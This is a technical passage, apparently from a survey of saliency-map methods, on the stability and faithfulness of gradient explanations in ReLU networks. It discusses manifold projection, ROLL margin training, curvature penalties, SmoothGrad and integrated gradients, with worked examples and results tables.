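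For images, the tangent space has to be estimated. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbors in the training set. They gave it 30 dimensions, based on how well it reconstructed the images. This failed on CIFAR-10, where an image's nearest neighbors were different pictures rather than slight variations of it. For that dataset they trained one autoencoder per class. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then decodes it. The directions in which the decoded image changes most as the code varies approximate the tangent space. This took about 48 hours on four GPUs, and they consider ImageNet difficult and computationally demanding.

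After projection, the original and manipulated networks had similar maps, which suggests that the manipulation had mostly changed the maps along directions outside the manifold. The projected maps were also less noisy. They were much harder to manipulate than ordinary maps when a network was trained to change them directly, even with more than twice the weight on the manipulation goal. On Fashion-MNIST, the projected maps also did well in a pixel-removal test.

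Projection removes only changes perpendicular to the data surface. A slope jump c_j ∇z_j becomes c_j P∇z_j, where P is the projection, so the part of the jump along the surface remains. The guarantee also requires the two classifiers to agree on the whole surface, but a test set covers only finitely many points. The tiny ripple built from tent maps barely changes the outputs, but its slopes are steep, and projection leaves them unchanged if the data vary along the ripple's one input.

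### The manifold hypothesis

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) turn the idea behind this defense into a criterion for good explanations. They propose that a gradient-based explanation is more structured and explanatory the more it lies in the tangent space. They think a person would struggle to understand a change perpendicular to the manifold, because it produces an unnatural image.

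They measure alignment by dividing the length of the projected explanation by its full length. The result is 1 for an explanation entirely along the manifold and 0 for one perpendicular to it. To know the manifold exactly, they trained an autoencoder on MNIST, generated new digits from its 10-number codes, and trained classifiers on those digits. A random vector scores about √(k/d), where k is the dimension of the manifold and d is the number of pixel values, which is about 0.1 for k = 10 and d = 1,024. The gradient of a standard classifier scored 0.31, so only about a tenth of its squared length was along the manifold.

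Across six datasets, including chest X-rays and retinal photographs, the gradient was better aligned than chance but less well aligned than gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In a user study, participants made 300 comparisons on CIFAR-10 of which explanation better highlighted the object, choosing gradient times input 217 times and the gradient 36 times. The average alignment was 0.43 for gradient times input and 0.27 for the gradient. In 600 comparisons of pairs of MNIST explanations, participants judged the better-aligned one more structured 315 times and the other 143 times.

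This supports the claim that people find aligned maps clearer, but a clear map may not describe the network. Bordt and colleagues point out that even a random vector in the tangent space looks structured, though it is unrelated to the model. They therefore treat alignment as necessary but not sufficient. In one test, they removed the pixels that a method ranked as important, retrained the classifier and measured the loss of accuracy. On the generated digits, ranking pixels by the tangent space, without using the classifier, led to a larger loss than any of the explanation methods.

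High accuracy does not ensure that a classifier's gradients align with the tangent space of the data. Bordt and colleagues prove this with data on a closed curve, about half of which runs parallel to the first coordinate and half perpendicular to it. The label is the sign of the first coordinate. A two-layer ReLU classifier can achieve zero test error with a gradient that always points along that coordinate, so the gradient is tangent to the curve at about half the inputs and perpendicular to it at the rest.

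This example also counts against the hypothesis. On the perpendicular stretches, the gradient still identifies the only feature that determines the label, which is arguably the best explanation available. The tangent space describes the small changes possible at one point, but the classes may differ in a direction along which the data vary only at other points.

Training for robustness improves alignment. On the generated digits, adversarial training raised the gradient's score from 0.31 to 0.68. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) prove in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that, for very small random noise, a gradient lies close to the tangent space exactly when the model's response to noise outside the manifold is small relative to its total response. They also explain why a penalty on gradient length favors such models, even though it treats all directions equally. A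 classifier needs slopes along the data to tell the classes apart, but it can shrink the others without losing accuracy. They do not prove this explanation for neural networks, but their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit it. Standard ResNet-18 models were more sensitive to changes outside the manifold than along it. As the penalty grew, sensitivity outside the manifold fell first, and sensitivity along it fell only later, together with accuracy.

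Srinivas and colleagues also narrow the hypothesis, arguing that the gradient should lie on the "signal manifold", which includes only the variation that carries information about the class. The data manifold is broader. For photographs of dogs, it includes variation in the background as well as in the dog. They prove that the best possible classifier has gradients on the signal manifold, but finding the signal requires knowing which parts of an image matter, and people often use explanations to learn this.

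### Whether unused slopes are part of what a network does

One answer is that they are, because a network computes an output for every input, including inputs unlike any in its data, and the slopes outside the manifold determine how its output changes on those inputs. In the loan example, suppose a new law raises the tax rate from 40% to 41%. For the man with an income of 0.5, taxes rise from 0.200 to 0.205. The original classifier ignores taxes and still gives him a 72% chance of approval, while the manipulated one lowers his score by 5 and his chance to under 2%. The raw weights predict this drop exactly, but the projected weights do not show it. Attackers can also supply unusual inputs, and *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* proves that changes perpendicular to the data can alter a network's prediction.

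The opposite answer is that an explanation should account for the network's predictions on real inputs, and slopes that don't affect those predictions cannot do that. Bordt and colleagues hold that attributions unrelated to the data are not explanations, even if they are very important to the model. The loan example also supports this view. If an applicant's income rises by 0.1 while the tax rate stays at 40%, his taxes rise by 0.04 and his score by 0.01. Multiplying the rise in income by its raw weight of 400.1 gives a gain of about 40, whereas the projected weights give 0.01.

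But the projected weights also assign a positive weight to taxes in the original classifier, which does not use taxes. They describe how the output changes when the features change together as they do in the data, which is what an applicant needs to know to tell whether a higher income would help. A regulator checking whether the bank's formula uses a forbidden feature needs the raw weights, which describe how the output changes when one feature changes alone.

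## Training networks to have larger linear regions

Lee and colleagues use a training method that pushes region boundaries away from the training examples, so the exact gradient at each example stays valid over a larger neighborhood. By contrast, projecting an explanation onto the data does not remove any slope jumps along the data, and smoothing an explanation makes it describe a slightly different network.

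### Computing the region margin

Inside a region, the input z_j to hidden unit j is an affine function of x. Moving along ∇z_j changes z_j fastest, at a rate equal to the length of ∇z_j, so the hyperplane where the unit would switch lies at a distance of |z_j(x)| divided by that length. The region margin is the smallest of these distances:

```
margin(x) = min over hidden units j of  |z_j(x)| / ||∇z_j(x)||
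```

The formula for a deep unit's hyperplane holds only until a unit below it switches, so some of these hyperplanes are not where the formula puts them. The minimum distance is still correct, because the straight path to the nearest hyperplane crosses no other hyperplane first.

In the two-unit network f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 4 ReLU(x1 − x2), the second unit's input at (1.00, 1.01) is −0.01. Dividing the size of this input by the Euclidean norm of its gradient, √2, gives the margin of 0.007 found earlier. The first unit's boundary is 1.42 away. If the perturbation limit applies to each feature separately, as in attacks that may move every pixel by up to ε, the divisor is instead the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The margin is then 0.01/2 = 0.005, and raising x1 and lowering x2 by 0.005 reaches the diagonal.

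Computing ∇z_j for every hidden unit is slow with ordinary backpropagation, which needs a separate pass for each unit. Lee and colleagues instead freeze the activation pattern at x, which makes the network linear. They feed this network a zero vector and, for each of the D features, a vector with a 1 in that feature's position and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting the units' values for the zero vector from their values for the k-th vector gives the derivatives of all units with respect to feature k. All D + 1 vectors can be processed in one batch. For a network with four hidden layers of 300 units, this takes 8 layer operations, assuming unlimited parallelism, compared with 6,000 for backpropagation. In practice, the method was about 12 times faster than backpropagation.

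Reporting the margin alongside a gradient makes the explanation more useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that, for functions with bounded slopes, a gradient is informative about the function when reported with a radius of local stability but not when reported alone.

### The ROLL penalty

The obvious way to enlarge margins is to reward them in training:

```
minimize   sum over training examples of [ prediction loss − λ × margin(x) ]
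```

where λ sets how much the margin counts. This objective is hard to optimize. It contains a minimum over all units and a division by a gradient length, and the reward can grow without limit as that length shrinks. Lee and colleagues relax it in four steps to obtain ROLL (robust local linearity):

1. Dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. If no training example lies exactly on a boundary, one can therefore rescale the units until |z_j| is at least 1 for every unit and example.
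2. With |z_j| at least 1, the margin is at least 1 divided by the length of the longest ∇z_j. This lower bound replaces the margin.
3. Minimizing the squared length of ∇z_j replaces maximizing 1 over the length. A cost of C × max(0, 1 − |z_j|) replaces the strict requirement that |z_j| be at least 1.
4. So far only the worst unit counts for each example, which gives a large network little to learn from. ROLL averages over a chosen percentage of the worst units, or over all of them.

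With all units included, the penalty for an example x is

```
λ × average over hidden units j of [ ||∇z_j||² + C × max(0, 1 − |z_j|) ]
```

A support vector machine, a linear classifier that keeps its boundary as far as possible from the data, minimizes a similar sum. ROLL, however, uses no labels, so each unit must be clearly on or clearly off at x, but either is acceptable.

At (1.00, 1.01) in the two-unit network, with C = 1, the penalty is 2 for the first unit and 2 + 0.99 = 2.99 for the second. Training can remove the 0.99 by shifting the second unit's threshold so that it computes ReLU(x1 − x2 − 1), which increases the margin to 0.71. The neighboring input (1.01, 1.00) then lies in the same region and gets the same gradient, (1, 1). The network's output there rises from 1.97 to 2.01, which increases the prediction loss if the original drop in output was real.

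The second unit's output weight of −4 doesn't appear in this calculation. ROLL shortens ∇z_j but doesn't directly limit the weights from the last hidden layer to the output, so a network can have wide regions with large jumps in the gradient between them.

For images, even D + 1 passes per example are too many. The sum of the squared gradient lengths is also a sum over input features, so Lee and colleagues estimate it from a few randomly chosen features. On MNIST, a training step took 1.3 milliseconds without the penalty, 27 with the full penalty and 3.0 with three sampled features. Accuracy and margins with three sampled features were comparable to those with the full penalty.

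### Ten thousand digits, ten thousand regions

Lee and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 300 units on MNIST and measured the margin at each of the 10,000 test images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They also counted the linear regions containing those images. The number of distinct activation patterns is an upper bound on this count, and the number of distinct local slopes is a lower bound. Here the two bounds were close enough to give a single number.

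| Training | Accuracy | Regions holding test images | Median margin | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0091 |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 0.107 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 | 0.4345 |

ROLL increased the median margin 15-fold with accuracy unchanged to the nearest percentage point, and about 50-fold with a one-point drop in accuracy. In a recurrent network that identified speakers from short recordings of Japanese vowels, it increased margins about 4-fold at equal accuracy and 20-fold with a one-point drop. However, Lee and colleagues tuned that network on the test set.

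These margins are still small. The smallest possible change to one pixel in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or 0.0039. In the ordinary network, at least three quarters of the test images had a margin below 0.0013, so the ball where their explanation provably holds contains no other image that a file could store. The median ROLL margin of 0.0092 allows a change of two brightness levels in one pixel, and the margin of 0.0297 allows seven. Shifting a pen stroke so that 20 pixels turn from black to white moves the image much farther, by √20, or about 4.5.

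The margin is the distance to a region's nearest boundary, and the region can extend much further in other directions. In the 97% network, some regions held two or more test images, which presumably lay much further apart than the largest margin. But at least 7,000 of the 10,000 images had a region to themselves. In the ROLL network with 98% accuracy, at most 28 images shared a region. When a region holds only one image, its exact explanation covers only one prediction, as with the credit applicants, nearly all of whom were alone in their regions.

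In the 98% network, images that shared a region always had the same label. In the 97% network, some regions contained similar-looking digits of different classes, such as 1s and 7s. Those images receive identical gradients, so they would get a perfect score in the nearest-neighbor test. The shared gradient is also correct, because within the region the network is a linear classifier that separates 1s from 7s with a single set of weights. However, the one-point drop in accuracy suggests that a single linear rule was not good enough for some images. If the regions grew until one covered all the data, the network would be a linear model.

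### Photographs

Lee and colleagues resized the photographs in Caltech-256, which has 256 classes, to 299 by 299 pixels. They fine-tuned an 18-layer residual network pretrained on ImageNet with and without ROLL, estimating the penalty from 360 of the 268,203 input values. They raised λ and C as far as validation accuracy allowed. Computing margins at this size took too much computation, so they measured how much the gradient changed when each pixel value changed by up to 8/256.

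The evaluation used 1,024 test images and measured gradient change as the sum of absolute differences between the gradient at the original image and the gradient at an altered one. The average change came from 8,000 altered images drawn at random, and the worst case came from a genetic algorithm, which needs no second derivatives. The algorithm started from 4,800 random candidates, and in each of 30 rounds it kept the quarter with the largest gradient change and replaced the rest with mixtures of pairs.

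| Change in the gradient | Ordinary | ROLL |
|---|---|---|
| Average change, median image | 777 | 732 |
| Worst change found, median image | 1,118 | 1,047 |
| Worst change found, most affected image | 5,474 | 3,883 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 80.7% | 80.8% |

For the median image, ROLL reduced both the average and the worst-case change by about 6%. The largest change for any image fell by 29%. In each network, the predicted label changed for only about 40 of the 1,024 altered images, so nearly all of this instability occurred without changing the prediction.

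These results differ from those on MNIST partly because of scale. Changing every pixel value by 8/256 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 16, thousands of times the margins on MNIST. Over that distance the input probably crosses a great many boundaries in either network, so the change in the gradient depends on how large the jumps are and whether they cancel. The penalty was also weaker here than on MNIST, because a stronger one reduced accuracy. Lee and colleagues conclude that ROLL also stabilizes gradients across regions. Their results support this for the worst images but show little effect on typical ones.

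### How close boundaries are in ordinary networks

The small margins of the ordinary MNIST network are close to what theory predicts. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* proves that, in networks with random weights, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of hidden units. Along a line, each unit's input typically crosses zero only a few times, so the number of boundaries grows roughly in proportion to the number of units. In the paper's fully connected MNIST networks, the average distance multiplied by the number of units stayed between 0.4 and 1.5 throughout training.

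For Lee and colleagues' network, which has 1,200 units, that range is 0.0003 to 0.0013. The middle half of their test images had margins in exactly this range, though the images and averages being compared were not quite the same. The ROLL networks had median margins of 11 and 36 divided by the number of units, well above what ordinary training produced. If the rule also held for a network with a million units, the typical margin would be about a millionth.

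In the worst case, such as a chain of tent maps, a network has exponentially many pieces for its size. Adding a little random noise to the chain's weights and biases removes most of them, which suggests that ordinary networks rarely come near the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, also prove that the average number of patterns in a random network of any depth is at most the number of units raised to the number of input features. This limit is weak for images. With 784 pixels and 1,200 units, it is larger than the simple limit of 2^1,200, and it becomes smaller than the simple limit only above roughly ten thousand units.

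A count of regions over the whole input space also includes places where no data lie. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, therefore define "local complexity" as the density of boundaries near the data, averaged over small random shifts of the biases. They derive the approximation

```
local complexity ≈ sum over units j of the average of  ||∇z_j|| × ρ(z_j)
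```

where ρ is a bell curve centered on zero and the average covers only inputs at which unit j affects the output. A unit adds most when its input is near zero and has a long gradient. These are the same two quantities that ROLL penalizes, so ROLL amounts to a penalty on boundary density around the training examples.

Patel and Montúfar use this measure to relate boundaries to slopes. They define the total variation of a network as the average length of its gradient over the data, and prove that, apart from some error terms,

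```
total variation  ≤  constant × local complexity × (steepest slope of the layers above)
```

A network with few boundaries near its data must therefore have small gradients there, unless its upper layers are steep. Small gradients in turn limit how much the slope can jump between neighboring regions. The steepness factor weakens this conclusion for explanations, because larger output weights increase that factor, along with every gradient and jump, without moving a boundary. Patel and Montúfar caution that the bound may not fully explain how boundary density and gradient size change together during training, since the steepness changes too.

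The main experiment used a network with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images. Late in training, local complexity and total variation both dropped, and the network became harder to fool. Stronger weight decay typically gave lower local complexity.

This late drop seems to conflict with the earlier finding that distances to boundaries stay roughly constant, but those experiments ran for only 20 epochs, during which regions first expanded and then contracted. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, describe a third phase, long after test accuracy has leveled off, when boundaries move away from the data again. They found it in fully connected and residual networks, vision transformers and small language models. In the larger Pythia language models, it came relatively early in training.

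To count nearby boundaries, researchers place a small frame of points around an input, pass it through the network, and count the units whose input is positive at some points and negative at others. They attribute the late drop in this count to massive activations, a few hidden values that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. If one such value dominates the input to a layer, it keeps most units' inputs far from zero. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, setting the four largest activations to zero raised the boundary count from 11.7 to 43.1, while zeroing four random ones left it at 11.6. But zeroing the largest four also cut accuracy from 63% to 26%, so it damaged the network in other ways. The researchers' proof covers fully connected residual networks, but not attention or normalization.

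If ordinary long training widens regions, it may also stabilize gradient explanations without extra work. But Fahradyan and colleagues tested attacks on the predictions and did not compare gradients at neighboring inputs.

### Networks with low curvature

Another approach is to replace ReLU with a smooth activation function. The network then has no region boundaries, so its gradient changes gradually, at a rate that depends on its curvature. Because of this dependence, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* argues for changing the training method rather than the explanation method.

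Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, measure curvature as the size of the second derivatives divided by the length of the gradient. Without the division, a network could appear less curved just by having smaller slopes. They prove that if this curvature is at most δ everywhere, moving the input a distance r changes the gradient by at most r δ e^(rδ) times its own length, which is roughly r δ times its length for small r.

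Computing second derivatives at every training step is slow, so they penalize an upper bound built from the individual layers. Each layer contributes the curvature of its activation times the steepness of the layers up to it. To control the first factor, they use softplus with a constant subtracted,

```
(1/β) log( (1 + e^(βt)) / 2 )
```

which approaches ReLU for large β and the straight line t/2 as β goes to zero. (Plain softplus goes to infinity there.) Training learns β for each layer, with a penalty for large values. To control the steepness, they rescale each weight matrix so that it never lengthens its input, and penalize the amount by which batch normalization stretches it.

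The experiments used CIFAR-100 and an 18-layer residual network. The baseline network used softplus with β = 1,000, which is nearly identical to ReLU. The last column gives accuracy after an attack that moves each image a distance of 0.1 to try to make the network misclassify it.

| Training | Average curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per epoch | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 271 | 77.4% | 100 | 37.6% |
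| Low-curvature penalty | 70 | 77.3% | 160 | 39.7% |
| Softplus with weight decay | 70 | 77.4% | 100 | 38.0% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 89 | 77.2% | 270 | 61.1% |
| Both penalties | 25 | 77.3% | 350 | 63.4% |
| CURE, which penalizes curvature at the data | 116 | 76.5% | 500 | 61.3% |
| Adversarial training | 64 | 77.0% | 500 | 64.7% |

The combined penalties cut curvature by a factor of 10 and lowered accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point, which is within the variation between runs. When Srinivas and colleagues added random noise of length 0.001 to 0.1, the gradients of the low-curvature models changed about a tenth as much as the baseline's. By the approximate formula, at a distance of 0.01 the gradient could change by up to 2.7 times its own length in the baseline and up to a quarter of its length with both penalties. At a distance of 0.1, the formula gives no useful limit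 even for the best model. The test used random noise and the gradient of the loss, so it doesn't show how much the explanation of a class score would change under noise chosen by an attacker.

Plain softplus with ordinary weight decay, which Dombrowski and colleagues proposed in later work, matched the low-curvature penalty without adding training time. Most of the benefit of using that penalty alone may therefore come from the smoother activation. Neither method made the predictions much harder to attack, but penalizing gradient length did. This supports Lee and colleagues' point that gradient stability and prediction stability are different properties.

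These methods train the smooth network that makes the predictions, so its gradient is the true slope of the model in use, whereas β-smoothing takes the explanation from a smoothed copy of a ReLU network. The explanation is no longer exact over a stretch around the input, as it is in a ReLU network. For a typical MNIST image in an ordinary ReLU network, that stretch was 0.0006 long in the worst direction. The low-curvature experiments cover only convolutional and fully connected layers, and Srinivas and colleagues leave self-attention, the main component of language models, to future work.

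## Averaging gradients over many regions

Lowering curvature and enlarging activation regions require training the network differently. Averaging the gradient over many points around an input works on a finished network without changing it, and jumps in slope in opposite directions partly cancel in the average.

### SmoothGrad

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) plotted how a gradient changes between a photograph and a copy that looks identical but has added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They moved in small steps along the straight line from the photograph to the copy. At each step they recorded the gradient of the class score with respect to the three color values of one pixel, as a fraction of the largest entry in the whole gradient. All three values fluctuated sharply.

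Their remedy is to make n noisy copies of the image, compute the gradient at each copy and take the mean:

```
SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [ ∇f(x + z1) + ∇f(x + z2) + ... + ∇f(x + zn) ]
```

Each z is an image of independent Gaussian noise. Smilkov and colleagues recommend about 50 copies and a noise level of 10 to 20% of the difference between the image's highest and lowest pixel values. If an image has 150,000 pixel values ranging from 0 to 1, noise of 15% moves it a Euclidean distance of about 58. The median region margin in Lee and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network was 0.0006, so each copy is almost certainly in a different region from the original.

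Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye on 200 images, because nobody knows the correct map for a photograph. They found the averaged maps clearer than plain gradients, but a viewer who sees that a map outlines the object still cannot tell whether the network used the object.

### The gradient of a blurred network

Averaging works because the average gradient is itself the exact gradient of another function. Let g be a blurred copy of the network, whose output at x is the average of f(x + z) over all possible noise z. If x moves by a small step, every f(x + z) changes by its own slope times that step, so g changes by the average slope times the step:

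```
g(x)   = average of f(x + z)
∇g(x)  = average of ∇f(x + z)
```

The kinks of a ReLU network don't break the identity between the averaged gradient and the gradient of the smoothed model, because a noisy input lands exactly on a boundary with probability zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that the identity fails for a variant of SmoothGrad that averages the gradients' absolute values, since that average is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

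The averaged gradient changes slowly because the averages at two nearby inputs are taken over almost the same distribution of points. If the inputs are a tenth of the Gaussian noise's standard deviation apart, their distributions overlap by 96%, and only the remaining 4% can make the averages differ.

In the two-unit network f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 4 ReLU(x1 − x2), averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input replaces the second unit's on/off state with the fraction of copies that turn it on. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate, that fraction is 47% at (1.00, 1.01) and 53% at (1.01, 1.00). Between these two points, the exact gradient changes from (1, 1) to (−3, 5), while the averaged gradient changes only from (−0.89, 2.89) to (−1.11, 3.11).

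The rippled function x + 0.01 T10(x), built from ten tent maps, shows how wide the noise has to be. Its linear pieces are about 0.001 wide. The table gives the slope of the blurred function at the two neighboring points used earlier.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Slope at 0.300 | Slope at 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| none | −9.24 | 11.24 |
| 0.0005 | −1.10 | 3.31 |
| 0.001 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

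Noise twice as wide as one piece is enough to recover the slope of 1 visible on a graph of the function. But these values assume infinitely many copies. Each copy has a slope of either −9.24 or 11.24, so the mean of 50 copies has a standard error of 10.24/√50, about 1.4, and can easily have the wrong sign. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take roughly 10,000 copies. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a proof that the same square-root rate holds for SmoothGrad in general, with an error that depends on the longest gradient. It also cites measurements in which gradient noise grows with depth, so deeper networks probably need more copies.

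### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, averages along a line instead of over a cloud. One chooses a baseline u, often a black image, and averages the gradient at all points on the line from u to x. The attribution of feature i is

```
IG_i(x) = (x_i − u_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i along the line from u to x
```

In a ReLU network, this average weighs each region's gradient by the share of the line that lies in the region. The attributions obey a sum rule, often called completeness:

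```
IG_1(x) + IG_2(x) + ... + IG_D(x) = f(x) − f(u)
```

Over a small step along the line, the output changes by the sum of each feature's slope times the distance that feature moves. Adding up each feature's terms over all the steps gives its attribution, so the attributions sum to the total change in output. Integrated gradients has this property in any ReLU network, gradient times input has it only when the constant of the local affine map is zero, and SmoothGrad generally lacks it.

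For the ripple with baseline 0, the average slope is 1.03 at x = 0.300 and 1.01 at x = 0.301, so integrated gradients also removes the fluctuation. But it does this only if the line crosses the regions whose slopes need to cancel, which depends on the baseline. In the two-unit network:

| Baseline | Attributions at (1.00, 1.01) | Attributions at (1.01, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.00, 1.01) | (−3.03, 5.00) |
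| (1, 0) | (0.00, 5.01) | (−0.03, 5.00) |
| (0, 1) | (1.00, 0.01) | (0.97, 0.00) |

With the baseline at zero, integrated gradients is no more stable than gradient times input, because the network has no biases. Scaling an input therefore never switches a unit, and the whole line from zero to the input lies in one region. The other two baselines give stable attributions, but nearly all the attribution goes to x2 with one and to x1 with the other. Both results are correct, since each explains how the output differs from its value at that baseline. A feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero attribution, so with a black baseline, black pixels get none.

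### What the average gives up

The averaged map (−0.89, 2.89) is the exact gradient of the blurred network, but it is not the gradient in either region of the original two-unit network. At (1.00, 1.01), the blurred network outputs 1.80 and the original outputs 2.01. β-smoothing, which replaces ReLU with a smooth function, also gives the gradient of a modified network.

The user also chooses the noise width, and different widths can give different explanations. Noise far narrower than the region margin returns the exact gradient, and extremely wide noise returns nearly the same map for every input. Wide noise also pushes pixels outside their valid range of values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that about 12.6% of SmoothGrad's sampling in its test fell outside this range, and attributes some of the noise left in the maps to these samples. For a pure black pixel, half of the noisy copies are darker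 than black. Training on real images places little constraint on the gradients at these invalid inputs, as with slopes outside the data manifold, but they still enter the average.

### Does smoothing cost faithfulness?

It seems obvious that an explanation moves away from the network as it becomes smoother. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, argue that moderate smoothing can make it both more stable and more faithful. They define two scores for an explanation h, where lower is better:

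```
infidelity(x)   = average over changes I of  ( I · h(x) − [ f(x) − f(x − I) ] )²
sensitivity(x)  = largest value of ||h(y) − h(x)|| over all y within r of x
```

Infidelity is the mean squared error of using the explanation to predict how the output responds to a change I in the input. The evaluator chooses which changes to include. Sensitivity resembles the local Lipschitz estimate but does not divide by distance, so it stays finite for inputs at a region boundary.

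At (1.00, 1.01) in the two-unit network, raising x1 by 0.1 changes the output by −0.26, and lowering it by 0.1 changes the output by −0.10. The exact slope of 1 correctly predicts the effect of lowering x1 but is off by 0.36 for raising it, so its infidelity over these two changes is 0.065. The averaged slope of −0.89 is off by about 0.18 for both, but its infidelity is 0.033, which makes it the better explanation at this scale. No single slope for x1 has an infidelity below 0.032.

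Yeh and colleagues give an example where averaging works much better. The gradient of their function of two features, a and b, alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in strips one unit wide. At (20, 11.9) the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b is irrelevant, but increasing b to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. The average gradient over a very large neighborhood is close to (0.5, 0.5), which correctly predicts this rise of 2.

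They also prove that a smoothed explanation is never more sensitive than the average unsmoothed explanation around the input. Their bound on infidelity is conditional. Smoothing lowers infidelity when the errors of neighboring explanations have different signs and cancel, and when the output's response to a change varies much less from point to point than the explanation does. The theorem allows the ratio measuring this variation to reach 0.71, but the bound's denominator is positive only when the ratio is below 0.25.

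In the experiments, they averaged each explanation over 200 points drawn uniformly from a box extending 0.2 on either side of each pixel value. They scored 50 images per dataset and scaled each map to length one before measuring sensitivity. For the first two rows of the table, the change I replaces the digit with a noisy black image. For the other rows, it blacks out random square patches, and the maps are multiplied by the input.

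| Explanation | Sensitivity, plain | Sensitivity, averaged | Infidelity, plain | Infidelity, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 1.08 | 0.90 | 16.03 | 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
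| ImageNet, integrated gradients | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

On MNIST, SmoothGrad reduced the gradient's sensitivity from a level corresponding to a cosine similarity of 0.63 to one corresponding to 0.97, and it more than halved the gradient's infidelity. On CIFAR-10, however, it left the sensitivity of gradient times input at 1.15, and on ImageNet it reduced infidelity by only 0.01. Yeh and colleagues' conclusion that SmoothGrad improved both scores for every method on every dataset is therefore too strong for these two photographic datasets.

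These tests also make large changes to the input. Deleting a whole digit moves the input across many regions, and the exact gradient describes only one of them, so an average over a wider area has an advantage. When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius on MNIST from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell and then gradually rose.

A small user study suggests that lower infidelity did not make the averaged map more useful. Yeh and colleagues made images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one model to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations and guessed which half the model used. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients and 50% with SmoothGrad, no better than chance, even though SmoothGrad had lower infidelity (0.38 versus 0.55). With an explanation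 computed to minimize infidelity for exactly these two halves, they were right 88% of the time.

In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that combining a non-robust model with a smoothing kernel gives strictly more robust explanations, but that with SmoothGrad the added robustness can make the explanations less faithful. They argue that this trade-off holds for any model, and report supporting experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

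The disagreement comes largely from how faithfulness is defined. According to *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), Tan and Tian's metric amounts to matching the model's gradient when the perturbations are Gaussian and the comparison uses Euclidean distance. Any average that differs from the exact gradient then scores worse. Yeh and colleagues' infidelity metric measures how well an explanation predicts the effect of larger changes, and a somewhat wider average can score better on it. In the two-unit example, the averaged slope is less faithful than the exact gradient under a gradient-matching metric but more faithful under infidelity.

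Both papers find that the conflict is weaker in a robust model, because its explanations are fairly stable without smoothing. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one. Gradient times input had an infidelity of 2.42 on the ordinary network and 0.36 on the robust one, where SmoothGrad lowered it only to 0.35.

### Averages in recent work

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, consider a different kind of stability, whether a map stays the same when the network is retrained on other data. They trained networks on two disjoint halves of ImageNet and compared the maps for the same test image. SmoothGrad maps agreed considerably better than plain gradients did, but they could look very different from either network's plain gradient. In their theory, an upper bound on the instability shrinks as the noise level σ grows, while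 an upper bound on the distance from the original gradient grows in proportion to σ.

The second bound cannot hold for every input of a ReLU network. If an input is right next to a boundary, about half of its noisy copies fall on each side however small σ is, so the averaged gradient differs from the exact one by about half the jump in slope. Very narrow noise therefore does not guarantee a faithful map.

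Like Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, Ye and Farnia conclude that an explanation should stay close to the original gradient when it is used for debugging, and should be stable when it is used to learn about a phenomenon.

SmoothGrad produces a simpler but less faithful map by the measure that Mehrpanah and colleagues use. They treat this map as the explanation of a smoother substitute for the network, and measure unfaithfulness as the difference in average spatial frequency between it and the network's own map. Any removal of graininess therefore counts as a loss of faithfulness, whether or not the graininess affected predictions.

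Researchers still routinely use SmoothGrad. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) describes it as a way to mitigate "local gradient shattering" when explaining weather forecasts. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses it to reduce noise in maps of how training images influence a prediction, but acknowledges that it is unclear whether this noise reflects real features of the model.

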